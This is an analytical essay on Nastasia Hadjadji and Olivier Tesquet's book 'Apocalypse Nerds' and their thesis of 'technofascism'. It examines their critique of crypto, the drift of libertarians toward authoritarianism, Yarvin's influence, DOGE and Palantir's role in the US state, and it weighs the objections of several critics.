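# Nastasia Hadjadji's "Apocalypse Nerds" and its critique of Silicon Valley ideology

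## Hadjadji's work and the argument of "No Crypto"

"Apocalypse Nerds" is an essay on the politics of Silicon Valley by two French journalists, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet. Éditions Divergences published it in September 2025, eight months into Donald Trump's second term. Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that "technofascists" have taken power in the United States. They define technofascism as the combination of an authoritarian libertarianism, held by part of the tech elite, and a fascist-like exercise of state power. This combination seems odd at first, since libertarians want markets to do most of what governments do, while fascists want a state without limits. Hadjadji had been working on the libertarian side since her first book, "No Crypto" (2023), a hostile inquiry into bitcoin and its promoters.

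Hadjadji approaches technology through political economy, asking who owns it, who pays for it and which public policies favour it. *Nastasia Hadjadji*, a profile published by the Lyon festival Nuits sonores to announce her talk in May 2025, lists Le Monde, Libération, the magazine Usbek & Rica, the tech-critical newsletter Synth and the programme Tracks among her outlets. Tesquet works in the investigations unit of the magazine Télérama and has long written about surveillance technology.

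In French politics her main target has been Emmanuel Macron, who ran for president in 2017 on the promise of a "start-up nation". Hadjadji criticized the slogan in an interview with the podcaster Paris Marx, published by The Nation as *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell* (2024). She said Macron wanted to attract foreign tech money and to make the state itself run like a young company, agile and cheap. She blamed the second ambition for the damage. In her account, the state cut budgets in the name of efficiency and paid consulting firms to move public services online, and the new systems shut some people out of housing and unemployment benefits. She found it ironic that unemployment insurance supports founders while they set up their firms, which probably makes the agency that pays it the country's biggest backer of start-ups. She relied on individual cases, from hospitals to Uber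 drivers, and told Marx that she did not have the investment figures in mind. She also dated the first assaults on the welfare state to the 1980s, so when she calls Macron's "unprecedented" she must mean its scale.

Macron courted the crypto industry, among other industries. He took a selfie with Changpeng Zhao, then head of the exchange Binance, while the US Department of Justice was investigating the company. Binance hired two prominent figures from the AMF, the French financial markets regulator. Hadjadji told Marx that she is among those who call crypto a scam, "for the most part".

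The joint book brought her a wider audience. She and Tesquet recorded an episode of the podcast Trench Tech (2025) on 4 September. They met readers in Geneva on 28 September, at AUBP's *Philo aux Bains* (2025), and in Montreuil, just outside Paris, on 8 October, at Café-Librairie Michèle Firk's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025). Ugo Palheta, who hosts a podcast on fascism past and present, interviewed them for Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*. Their longest printed exchange is *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), an interview with Henri Verdier and Jean-Louis Missika for the review La Grande Conversation, dated 19 January 2026. In it, Missika argued that most tech chiefs had rallied to Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt again if the Democrats won. Scholars have begun to cite the book, and Durand Folco (2026), in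 *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, counts it among the works that deepened the concept of technofascism. "No Crypto" had already reached public radio through a France Inter episode on bitcoin, which martoni (2024), in *Pourquoi le rêve du bitcoin est fini*, recommended to readers of a free-software site.

Several of these hosts share the authors' politics. The most detailed criticism of Hadjadji's method came earlier, also from the left, in *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, Paul Haupterl's review of "No Crypto" for the journal Contretemps.

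### From the cypherpunks to the crypto industry

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose accounts are kept in a blockchain, a public register of every transaction that anyone can download, instead of by a bank. Without a bank to decide which new entries are valid, bitcoin relies on proof of work. Computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and collects new bitcoins, which is why people call the activity mining. Anyone who wanted to falsify the register would need more computing power than the honest miners, so the system's security depends on consuming electricity. As more machines join, the puzzle gets harder, and mining begins to require specialised hardware and cheap electricity.

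Hadjadji traces this invention to the cypherpunks, activists who wanted cryptography to protect individuals from the state. (The transcript of the 2026 interview has "cyberpunks" and places them in the late 1960s, but the people in the book are the cypherpunks.) In Haupterl's retelling of her genealogy, these heirs of the American counterculture drew close to libertarian circles from the late 1980s. In 1987 one of them, Chuck Hammill, addressed a libertarian gathering called the Future Freedom Conference. In 1992 the cypherpunks started a mailing list, whose subscribers included Julian Assange, the future founder of WikiLeaks, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would become a major financier of the crypto industry. The cypherpunks and libertarians shared a concern for privacy. Hadjadji thinks the libertarians prevailed, as the hopes of emancipation faded and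 the crusade against states and central banks remained. She calls the result cyberlibertarianism, the belief that digital networks should escape government and that markets should order them. David Golumbia used the word as the title of a book, which Sébastien Broca (2025) reads critically in *Cyber et libertaire*.

Several attempts at private digital money came before bitcoin: David Chaum's e-cash in 1990, Wei Dai's b-money, and Nick Szabo's Bit Gold between 1998 and 2005. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities grew more suspicious of anonymous payment systems, and by the end of the 2000s a series of gold-backed digital currencies had failed too. On this account, part of the trouble was that the project contradicted itself by trying to create a monetary institution without an institution.

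The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of bitcoin on 31 October 2008, during the financial crisis. Governments were rescuing banks with public money, which created an audience for a currency without banks. The price rose from about $1,000 in 2013 to $20,000 in 2017. Fraud grew with it, and the larger crypto companies sought out the financiers and central bankers whom crypto's founding texts had denounced. Hadjadji sums this up as an equation, "Big Finance + Big Crypto", with a heart as the result. She argues that crypto's reactionary intellectual roots explain why it interests Steve Bannon, Éric Zemmour and Peter Thiel, the investor behind the surveillance company Palantir.

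### "Decentralisation" as a code word

Crypto's promoters offer decentralisation as freedom from big government and big finance. Hadjadji asks what coordinates people once the central institution is gone, and her answer for crypto is the market. She is careful to say that this has nothing to do with the autonomy of the *zones à défendre*, sites that French protesters occupy and run themselves. She finds the same market politics in the demonising of central banks, in the doctrine that inflation comes entirely from the creation of money, and in the boast that a blockchain lets people deal with one another without trust, which presupposes a society where distrust is general and permanent. In this vocabulary, freedom means being able to escape public supervision. She concludes that "decentralisation" is "a coded expression for a world where deregulated markets orchestrate collective life".

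The argument combines a claim about outcomes with a claim about meaning, and the two need different evidence. Haupterl reports that five companies control 85% of bitcoin's computing power, which is good evidence that the egalitarian promise failed. But it doesn't show what the people who made the promise meant by it, and "coded" is a claim about meaning. That claim is easy to support for the group Hadjadji calls the "ideologues", who see themselves as heirs of Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand. But she also describes "idealists" on the left, who are not speaking in code when they hope that a people's bitcoin could prevent another bank rescue, or another ordeal like the one Greece's creditors imposed. Hadjadji can still say that they are mistaken about where decentralisation leads, but that is a claim about outcomes.

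Hadjadji argues that bitcoin mining burdens Texas residents in four ways, even if they have never bought a coin. The mining companies get tax exemptions, which the public has to make up for. Their machines push up the price of electricity. When a heatwave strains the grid, the state pays the companies to switch off. They do not necessarily do so, and a mine that keeps running adds to the strain, so residents instead face power cuts or the threat of them.

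Hadjadji's example of "crypto-colonialism" is El Salvador, which under President Nayib Bukele became the first country to make bitcoin an official currency. The state, already short of money, paid crypto advisers and contractors $425 million, roughly $70 per inhabitant. Hardly anyone used the resulting payment system, which was prone to fraud. It also opened a legal channel for turning crypto into US dollars, at the expense of the central bank's limited reserves. Later events have mostly supported her argument. In January 2025, El Salvador's legislature made it voluntary for businesses to accept bitcoin, to meet the terms of a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund.

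### Haupterl's objections

Haupterl accepts a good deal of this, but he objects that Hadjadji reaches her verdict too early, and on energy he is right. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced proof of work with proof of stake, under which a participant's chance of validating the next batch of transactions rises with the number of tokens they hold. Participants no longer have to race each other, and Ethereum's energy consumption fell by nearly 100%. Hadjadji knows about low-energy blockchains, but they don't change her conclusion. She invokes the rebound effect, the tendency of cleaner equipment to lead to more equipment, and rules blockchain out of any ecologically tolerable future. The rebound effect is not enough to support that conclusion, because after a 99% cut, consumption would have to grow a hundredfold to return to its original level.

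Some of Hadjadji's argument still holds. Bitcoin, about half the crypto market by value when Haupterl wrote, still runs on proof of work, so her point about the Texan bill remains valid. El Salvador's losses had little to do with electricity. And a system that favours whoever owns the most tokens fits her account of decentralisation at least as well as mining does.

Hadjadji and Haupterl also disagree about value. Following the programmer David Gerard, Hadjadji says that a crypto token is worth only what the next buyer will pay, whereas shares and official currencies have an "intrinsic" value that comes from a company's or a country's wealth. Haupterl, drawing on Marx's theory of fictitious capital, argues that securities traded on financial markets are just as fictitious and speculative. "Intrinsic" is a loose word, especially for money, but a shareholder has a legal claim on a company's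 profits, however wild the share price, while the holder of a bitcoin has no claim on anyone. Hadjadji's practical conclusion, that the crypto industry needs stricter rules, depends only on this difference.

Argentina is a harder case for Hadjadji's argument. Inflation there is chronic, and Haupterl points to people who hold crypto simply to preserve their savings. TSE Mag's *Is cryptocurrency a bright idea?* (2025) calls most cryptocurrencies too volatile to store value reliably, but a saver in Buenos Aires is comparing bitcoin with the peso. Some tokens also track the dollar, which removes the swings for as long as the peg holds. Pegs do break, and Hadjadji's own chronicle of 2022 includes the collapse of one such token, UST. She could reply that leaving the national currency is a libertarian act whatever the saver intends. Haupterl partly concedes this when he writes that such uses strengthen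 the individual against state regulation without necessarily bringing more equality or justice. But if "libertarian" covers both Peter Thiel and a family trying to keep its savings, the word no longer explains much.

He also cites MonedaPAR, an Argentine community currency that runs on a blockchain and has no speculative market. According to his footnotes, however, the technicians who maintain it openly treat it as a showcase for their services. This supports Hadjadji, who says something similar about crypto's humanitarian projects in Vanuatu.

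Haupterl's broadest objection is to what he calls a "fatality of origin". The book can give the impression that crypto must stay libertarian because libertarians shaped it at the start. Hadjadji's own history weakens that conclusion, since Assange and Andreessen were both on the same mailing list. The success of the cypherpunks' other great cause, private communication, weakens it too, because people of all political views now send encrypted messages. Rhea Myers, an artist who works with blockchains, recalls that success in The MIT Press Reader's *Of Crypto and Anarchism* and counts it as a gain for society.

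Hadjadji could best reply that a technology's design can preserve the purpose it was built for. Myers herself describes bitcoin as a practical solution to a problem in the cypherpunks' political project. They wanted money beyond the reach of governments, which explains why bitcoin's rules cap the supply at 21 million coins. Those rules still apply whoever uses it, so no public authority can issue more in a crisis. This argument works for bitcoin but does not extend to a blockchain with different rules. Hadjadji seems to partly recognize this, since near the end of "No Crypto" she asks whether a "non-capitalist and non-libertarian" use of such technologies is conceivable and leaves the question open.

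By 2026 Hadjadji was making a more modest historical claim, telling Verdier and Missika that reactionary thought and the tech world had always existed side by side and had sometimes formed alliances of convenience. Haupterl's objection does not apply to this version, because it does not claim that this proximity determined the tech world's future. But it also proves less. To connect Andreessen's presence on a mailing list in 1992 to an alliance with Trump, Hadjadji and Tesquet have to show what such men came to believe in between. For that they turn to paleolibertarianism, which combines free-market economics with a conservative and hierarchical view of society.

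## What the authors mean by technofascism

Hadjadji and Tesquet each gave Verdier and Missika a slightly different definition of technofascism. Tesquet defines it as the pairing of authoritarian libertarianism with fascist-like rule. For Hadjadji, it is the way modern technology remakes historical fascism and turns it against the institutions of political modernity, among which she lists the nation-state first. Technofascism in Tesquet's sense needs two parties and would end if they fell out, whereas in Hadjadji's it is a tendency that could outlive any particular alliance. Ugo Palheta, introducing the pair on Spectre, used the word even more broadly, for a constellation of ideas, a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism.

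Tesquet's definition is easier to check because it rests on the claims that American libertarianism became authoritarian, that the tech elite's politics changed with it, and that the second Trump administration governs in a fascist-like way.

### The libertarian turn to the right

France has no organised libertarian tradition, and Tesquet thinks this is why the French long took libertarianism to mean free markets plus personal freedom. That describes traditional libertarianism fairly well. Hadjadji explains that traditional libertarians would let adults buy drugs, carry guns and sell sex, because they consider each person sovereign over their own life. American libertarians were too few to get far alone, and Tesquet says that in the 1980s and 1990s they looked for allies among the paleoconservatives, on the right of the Republican Party. Durand Folco describes paleoconservatives as isolationists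 who want tariffs and a return to traditional values. This alliance produced paleolibertarianism. Tesquet calls its view of social hierarchy segregationist and comes close to calling it white supremacist.

Tesquet's main example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who published *Democracy: The God That Failed* in 2001. Hoppe ranks monarchy above democracy, on the grounds that a king who owns his country has reason to preserve its value. But his ideal has no state at all, so Tesquet isn't quite right to say that he wants a return to monarchy. In Hoppe's ideal society, every piece of land has a private owner, and owners who form a community can expel people whose way of life they reject, including communists, environmentalists and homosexuals. Hoppe sees no violation of anyone's liberty in this because the owners do the excluding. A libertarian can therefore arrive at an authoritarian society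 without giving up any libertarian premise.

Hoppe's current moved from the think tanks of Washington to the South, especially the Mises Institute in Alabama, and Tesquet claims that it became the centre of gravity of American libertarianism. His dating of the partnership between libertarians and traditionalists to the 1980s is open to doubt. In *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, a review for La Vie des idées of Arnaud Miranda's book on neoreaction, Tamara Boussac (2026) recalls that William F. Buckley, Frank Meyer and others around the magazine National Review planned from the 1950s to unite libertarians, traditionalists and anticommunists in one majority. If libertarians and traditionalists had already been partners for thirty years, a new partnership in the 1980s can't explain much. Tesquet could answer that Buckley's circle wanted to win elections, while Hoppe wanted to get rid of them.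 The novelty would then be the rejection of democracy, of which Hoppe is a good example. But the institute's location is weak evidence that most libertarians followed him.

### Yarvin and the tech elite

Tesquet argues that libertarianism was already the dominant politics of the tech elite, so when the libertarian mainstream shifted, the elite shifted with it, "almost mechanically". He thinks observers missed this because Google worked closely with the Obama administration, tech employees around San Francisco vote for Democrats, and Republicans kept complaining that progressive platforms censored them. He is right that Silicon Valley's liberal reputation was weak evidence of what its owners believed. But the shift can't have been mechanical, because someone has to bring new ideas to rich investors before they change their minds.

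The best candidate is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug. According to Tesquet, Hoppe is often described as a guiding figure for Yarvin. Yarvin argues that universities and the media form a "Cathedral" that keeps liberal democracy in place. He would replace democracy with a state run like a company, where a chief executive has a king's powers and residents are customers who can leave if they dislike the service. To bring this about, he proposed RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees") in 2012 and later a "butterfly revolution". As Durand Folco summarises the latter, a president campaigns openly on autocracy, purges the civil service, ignores the courts, co-opts Congress, centralises the police, closes universities and the established media, and calls his supporters into the streets. Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy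 were compatible, financed Yarvin. JD Vance acknowledged Yarvin's influence in 2024, the year he was elected vice-president.

Neoreaction is also called the "Dark Enlightenment". Tesquet credits the term to Yarvin, but it comes from the title of a 2012 essay by the British philosopher Nick Land, who built on Yarvin's ideas. The name fits the authors' claim that the movement descends from European writers who opposed the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Verdier asked whether people had really handed this tradition down for two centuries, or whether the authors said so for the intellectual beauty of it. Hadjadji insisted that the descent was real and pointed to Thiel's reading, in particular René Girard and Carl Schmitt. Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, held that politics begins when a sovereign decides who the enemy is. He also called for a strong state and a healthy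 economy. Hadjadji says the technofascists reject redistribution but keep Schmitt's strong state, meaning the army and the police, which companies can then automate and run, and this helps explain why libertarians would want a powerful state.

Tesquet gave Verdier a more careful answer. He described ideas that cross the Atlantic, change and come back. The French writer Renaud Camus came up with the "great replacement", the theory that immigrants are replacing native Europeans, and it has admirers in the United States. Tesquet says Yarvin met only Camus and Éric Zemmour when he visited Paris. It is much easier to document that living people borrow ideas from each other than to show that their ideas descend from Joseph de Maistre.

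Others explain these men's politics differently. Gil Durán, in Organizing My Thoughts' *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, says Thiel found his entire worldview in *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicts that democratic nation-states will collapse and that the very rich will live beyond the reach of their laws. This account leaves out Hoppe and Alabama. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor interviewed in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), dates the change much later. He thinks a small class of billionaires, among them Thiel, Musk and Andreessen, moved right in a backlash against MeToo and the social pressures that followed the pandemic. If Daub is right, the old books may explain which right-wing ideas these men adopted, but not why they moved right.

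Daub's "small class" also supports Missika's objection about pragmatism, since Missika too counted Thiel and Andreessen as a minority among the bosses. Tesquet answered by separating ideologues from opportunists. Steve Bannon and some of the national conservatives, he said, distrust the tech elite because people who have changed sides once could do it again. They make an exception for Thiel and for some of the South Africans and venture capitalists, such as David Sacks, but trust Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg much less. The distinction is sensible, but it concedes most of Missika's objection and narrows Tesquet's claim from "the elites of tech" to a faction of investors. It also relies on how Bannon's camp sorts the bosses, which is weak evidence of what the bosses think.

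Hadjadji answers Missika's objection differently, since her argument doesn't depend on the bosses believing anything. She calls her reading "more Marxist" than one that emphasises ideology. Thiel's biblical talk, she says, draws attention away from the interests of the companies he has invested in, while Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want their share of the defence budget. She exaggerates when she calls defence their main source of growth, since they grow mostly through advertising and cloud computing. Her answer also somewhat weakens the book, because if contracts explain the alliance, the long history from Hoppe to Yarvin mainly explains its vocabulary.

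The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which began to test Missika's prediction. They do not take control until January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the bosses will adapt.

### Fascism as a process

The word "fascism" has drawn the most direct attack. A month after the book came out, the philosopher Éric Sadin told Libération (2025) that "technofascism" was an astonishingly simplistic notion. Fascism, he said, is a century old and implies authoritarianism and the imposition of a single order. He sees today a coalition of interests, in which tech companies want profits, politicians think digital innovation is the future of capitalism, employers want to cut costs, and billions of users enjoy the convenience. That is a plausible account of why AI spreads, but it hardly addresses who governs in Washington, or how, and Hadjadji and Tesquet could accept all of it.

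Hadjadji complains that people in France expect you to be a historian before you use the category of fascism, and treat it as confined to the twentieth century. She relies on theories of fascism as a process as well as a regime, one that can start again in new forms when circumstances favour it. Technofascism is one such form, and another is "carbo-fascism", the drive to extract all the oil and gas there is and ignore the damage. Mussolini's rise is a good reason to think this way. He was prime minister for more than two years before he openly claimed dictatorial power, so a definition that fits only the finished regime would not have helped Italians in 1923. But a process needs recognisable stages, because otherwise almost any government that bullies its opponents could be at the start of one.

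Tesquet grants that nobody in the Trump administration claims the legacy of twentieth-century fascism, but he argues that certain constants remain, which he calls invariants. They include designated enemies and a break with democratic modernity. Hadjadji lists Trump's enemies as including immigrants, the radical left, Greta Thunberg and Barack Obama. By itself this proves little, since many populists who are not fascists also rely on having enemies. The more specific invariant is palingenesis, or rebirth, a term Tesquet takes from the historian Roger Griffin and uses here to mean the regeneration of a nation through purification. He finds it in transhumanist talk as well as on the religious right.

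However, Griffin defines fascism as a palingenetic form of populist *ultranationalism*, so the nation has to be reborn. A transhumanist who hopes to upload his mind also wants a rebirth, but for himself or perhaps the species. Hadjadji finds the nationalism in Trump's promise to restore America and in his base, the MAGA movement. The coalition then has all of Griffin's elements, although perhaps no single faction does. I think this is a fair use of Griffin as long as the coalition acts together. It is hard to reconcile with Hadjadji's own definition, though, in which technofascism attacks the nation-state first, whereas historical fascists worshipped it. Tesquet's answer is that the return to nations is only a stage, after which states will have to compete with private forms of sovereignty, but many of Trump's voters probably don't expect that.

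The better evidence is what the government does. Durand Folco points to $170 billion for immigration police, detention centres and deportations, to National Guard troops in mostly Democratic cities, and to the killing of Renee Nicole Good by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. He also cites political pressure on universities and the media. This evidence supports the label "authoritarian" without relying on the idea of palingenesis. But the president's party has just lost a national election, so the government has not done away with elections.

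### The Behemoth

The people around Trump disagree about much. Transhumanists and evangelicals disagree about whether salvation comes from machines or God, and the isolationists of the MAGA base have little in common with investors who want private cities. Tesquet says this is why technofascism got a cool reception at a recent National Conservatism Conference.

To explain how such a coalition can work, the authors borrow from *Behemoth*, a study of the Nazi state that the exiled German jurist Franz Neumann published in 1942. Neumann argued that the Third Reich, though it looked unified, was made up of rival powers that had to bargain with one another: the party, the army, the bureaucracy and big industry. Tesquet concludes that the regime drew its strength from organising and exploiting its internal conflicts, and that the leader's job was to make the factions coexist. In his account of the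 United States, Trump supplies the political energy, and Vance, whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel largely financed, connects the factions. So does Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz, who, according to Tesquet, presents venture capital as a way of helping to bring about the kingdom of God.

Missika has a point when he remarks that this is true of any power. Franklin Roosevelt's coalition included northern trade unionists and southern segregationists, and it can be understood without Neumann. The comparison is informative only if it explains what holds the factions together. Neumann's answer was terror, along with the factions' fear that they would all fall with the regime. Trump's allies are not in that position, and some could leave at any time.

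Tesquet answers that they share enemies, which is enough for a tactical alliance whose purpose is demolition. The historian Robert Paxton has similarly described fascist regimes as a combination of fascist dynamism and conservative order, held together by both sides' hatred of liberalism. Durand Folco argues that the coalition could not exist without a shared vision or story, and borrows Antonio Gramsci's term "historical bloc", a cross-class alliance bound by a common ideology. Yet he finds two ideologies in it, paleoconservatism for Trump's populists and a neoreactionary accelerationism for Silicon Valley, and concludes that the tech oligarchs rallied to Trump cynically. Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor do name a shared story. Their book *End Times Fascism*, which Hubert Guillaud reviewed in *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (2026), is about a convergence of apocalyptic fanaticisms.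 *Traitors to the Earth*, from Organizing My Thoughts, uses "end times fascists" to mean political figures steeped in a religious or quasi-religious belief that the world is about to end.

It should be possible to tell these explanations apart by what weakens the alliance. If common enemies hold it together, it should weaken as those enemies lose. If government contracts hold it together, it should weaken when the contracts go elsewhere. If a story about the end of the world holds it together, arguments over who gets saved should damage it badly.

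Tesquet, however, tends to treat incoherence as harmless. He thinks the tech right cares only about what works, and that the left is wrong to assume a movement needs a consistent doctrine before it can act. His example is the list of names in Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where Ayn Rand and an Italian Futurist appear alongside Andy Warhol. Hadjadji adds Javier Milei, the Argentine president, who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, asked Trump for a loan, and then did well in legislative elections. Missika, who had read the exit polls, thought Argentines had voted for the money. But the hosts of Trench Tech presented the authors' subject as a "coherent project". Nothing the factions do can count against the thesis if their agreement is taken as evidence of a project and their quarrels as evidence of the Behemoth's energy.

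I think the authors can avoid this problem, because Tesquet judges by whether things work. If a quarrel made the coalition lose something all its factions wanted, that would count against him. So would Thiel or Andreessen making peace with the Democrats, since they are supposed to be the committed ones. The book's subtitle, which says that the technofascists "have taken power", is easier to challenge. In January 2026 Tesquet said that the national conservatives and post-liberals were the ones imposing their agenda. If that lasts until the end of Trump's term, the United States may well have had an authoritarian government, but the technofascists will have been its junior partners.

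Boussac finds the same disorder within neoreaction, whose texts are often incoherent and sometimes contradict one another. Miranda, whose book she is reviewing, considers neoreaction the ideological matrix of Trump's second term, but even he sees no sign that anyone except Trump can hold the far right's tendencies together. Boussac also asks who, outside a narrow elite, has taken up these ideas. She cites the historian Lisa McGirr, who showed that conservative ideas changed American politics only once they had become part of people's daily lives. Tesquet and Hadjadji can reply that a handful of rich men with access to the White House don't need a mass following, but those men still depend on whoever can win the votes of people who want something else.

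### Doubts about the word

The artist Grégory Chatonsky rejects the term for different reasons. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme* he calls it conceptually lazy. He argues that it describes what anyone can see, billionaires backing an authoritarian president, and that "techno-" is an ornament on a fascism that would be the same without it. He says the word implies that technology is a neutral tool that fascists have picked up, and also that it inherits Heidegger's idea that modern technology is harmful in its essence. These criticisms contradict each other, since a neutral tool has no harmful essence. The first also does not apply to Hadjadji, who says that technology remakes fascism.

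Chatonsky's alternative is "vectofascism". Fascist rallies gathered people in one place under one giant portrait, whereas X sends each user a different feed, calculated to hold that user's attention, and can synchronise people who never meet. This difference is real, and Tesquet's definition doesn't account for it. But Chatonsky also claims that the Dark Enlightenment emerges from the mathematical properties of the vector spaces in which computers represent data, although Hoppe had made much of the case against democracy by 2001 in an ordinary book of political economy.

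Irénée Régnauld, a sociologist and essayist, uses the word "technofascism", though he puts it in quotation marks in his chapter on France. He told Thomas Lefèvre, in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste* (2026), that technology is not intrinsically fascist. In the introduction to *La sommation technologique*, published by La Fabrique in September 2026, he cites "Apocalypse Nerds" and warns that tech is not a single ideological bloc. The reactionaries are one tendency among others, and an old one. The historian Jeffrey Herf used the term "reactionary modernism" for an earlier version that was among the intellectual sources of Nazism. Régnauld mainly worries that denouncing American tech lets Europeans believe the danger comes from elsewhere. Vance came to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to attack European regulation, but the day before, Macron had announced €109 billion,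 most of it private money, for data centres in France. Régnauld thinks the two governments agreed on the essential point, digitising everything. He wants to know who the French reactionaries are and through which channels they are gaining ground.

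## How the authors say tech power enters the state

Régnauld's question about channels is easier to answer for the United States, where the authors name several. In Verdier and Missika's interview with her and Tesquet, Hadjadji said that one hollows out a state from the inside until its institutions collapse by themselves, rather than overthrowing it. She expects the state to remain but lose its redistributive role, while companies take over its army and police.

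These changes can happen separately. A government can cut benefits without handing policing to a contractor, or buy police software while pensions keep growing. So it matters which changes have happened since January 2025 and who caused them.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) looks like the obvious example. Trump created it by decree on the day he returned to office and put Elon Musk in charge. The authors did not bring it up with Verdier and Missika, but their hosts elsewhere did. Palheta, on Spectre, described Musk's job as cutting up what was left of the federal state, except its repressive apparatus. The announcement of their Geneva talk, AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025), mentions a state that "reprograms itself like a start-up". Neither description is the authors' own, but both fit Hadjadji's account.

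DOGE failed as a way to save money. Musk had promised to cut $2 trillion from the federal bureaucracy (Slobodian, Tarnoff and Guida, *It's Musk's World Now*, 2026). Federal spending instead rose by about 4% in the 2025 fiscal year, to around $7 trillion, because most of it goes on pensions, health care, interest and defence, which DOGE hardly touched. But the civilian workforce shrank by nearly a tenth that year. DOGE ceased to exist in November, eight months ahead of schedule, according to Le Grand Continent's *Le DOGE d'Elon Musk a cessé d'exister* (2025).

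Several writers think saving money was never DOGE's purpose. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, as summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), argues that the talk of efficiency masked a bid for control of the government's data. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, who wrote a book on "Muskism", told Verfassungsblog (2026) that they don't see DOGE as mainly an austerity programme, and they stress the state's growing dependence on private providers. Mühlhoff, in *The New Fascism Is Here*, expects a stripped-down administration that runs on automation and acts on predictions.

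DOGE's actions support the book's argument better than DOGE's accounts do. It started at the Treasury, where Musk's team took control of the government's payment system, as Fortune's *Elon Musk's young engineers pose the single greatest insider threat risk* (2025) reported. According to Contretemps, it then worked with Palantir on an interface that would let the Department of Homeland Security search tax records for undocumented taxpayers to deport. This is a little different from hollowing out the state, because the tax office still collects the money that pays for redistribution, but the immigration police can use its files.

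Congress produced the clearest example of the combination of less redistribution and more repression that Hadjadji describes. The budget law of July 2025 cut about $900 billion over ten years from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and included the $170 billion for immigration enforcement that Durand Folco cites. But Republicans had already tried to cut Medicaid in 2017, when few tech bosses supported Trump, and Social Security and Medicare, both larger than Medicaid, kept growing. Hadjadji is roughly right about the direction of policy, but an ordinary party vote explains much of it.

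### Palantir as a theory of the state

Tesquet's main example is Palantir. Its founders set it up in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September, because they believed that the intelligence agencies had failed to connect what they knew and that a private company could do it for them. The CIA's investment fund put in $2 million. Years later, when a Reddit user asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, he answered that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. Tesquet takes the joke seriously. He thinks Palantir's founders see the company as a model for the state, which they believe should become largely automated, free of deliberation, and built to take decisions. The first decision, as in Schmitt, is who the enemy is. Tesquet concludes that "Palantir is a theory of the state" because its software finds targets and ranks threats.

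Palantir's software joins databases that an agency used to keep apart. A model that the company calls an ontology turns rows in those databases into linked objects such as people, cars and addresses, so an officer can trace a family from a number plate. Le Grand Continent's *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination* describes the commercial side, in which the company places its engineers inside the agency and structures the agency's data around its proprietary ontology, until the agency can no longer get the data out. Hadjadji also draws on the work of the Italian researcher Francesca Bria, whose "Authoritarian Stack" maps how such systems spread into public policy, starting with security and defence.

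Millar (2026), in *What Palantir CEO's manifesto tells us*, reports that US immigration police use Palantir's products widely to carry out deportations, and that the Department of Homeland Security gave the company a contract of nearly $30 million for a new AI system in April 2025. Simpere (2026), in *Palantir, a Big Tech company at the heart of the Trump administration*, says the software makes it possible to trace migrants through tax data, phone records and even Medicaid files. Tesquet says that the armed branch of the punitive state is already "largely privatised" and that an algorithmic infrastructure makes the operational decisions. The claim about privatisation is too strong, since the agents who make the arrests are federal employees and $30 million is a tiny part of $170 billion. But the price of software is a poor guide to its importance, because whoever compiles the list of addresses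 has considerable influence over who gets arrested.

The claim about decisions is harder to judge. Palantir's military system, Maven, suggests targets and officers approve or reject them, so officers formally still decide. But Simpere reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of their campaign. Unless officers had checked most of those targets beforehand, they had less than a minute and a half per target on average.

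### Can a government leave?

Tesquet's evidence for dependence is a dispute between Palantir and the New York police. As he tells it, Palantir could say that the police were free to cancel, but that the company would take its formula with it and leave them with data they could no longer use. This is his paraphrase of the company's position, and press reports from 2017 give a more complicated account. BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir* reported that the police were cancelling the contract and wanted to move the analysis produced by Palantir's software into their own system. They complained that Palantir had not supplied all of it in a standard format. Route Fifty's *NYPD struggles to move crime analysis from Palantir to home-grown system* (2017) says that Palantir did hand over a file but "declined to provide a way to translate it", citing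 its intellectual property. The company denied the accusations. Complex's *NYPD Ending Contract With Tech Company That Helped Bust Bobby Shmurda* (2017) quotes its spokesperson as saying that customers can get their data and analysis at any time in an open format.

Both sides might have been telling the truth, because a file can be in an open format and still be useless without the scheme that explains it. That supports Tesquet's argument, but the police had already built the replacement, Cobalt, with IBM, so they could still analyse their own data. The most troubling fact, according to Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency*, was that neither the public nor the City Council had known about any of this, and the police kept it secret as much as the company did.

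Other customers have since left Palantir or tried to. The Intercept (2026) reports that New York's public hospitals are letting their deal with the company end after protests. They had paid it almost $4 million since 2023, mostly to improve their billing. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, as Tech Policy Press' *Palantir's UK troubles expose the limits of free tech deals* discusses.

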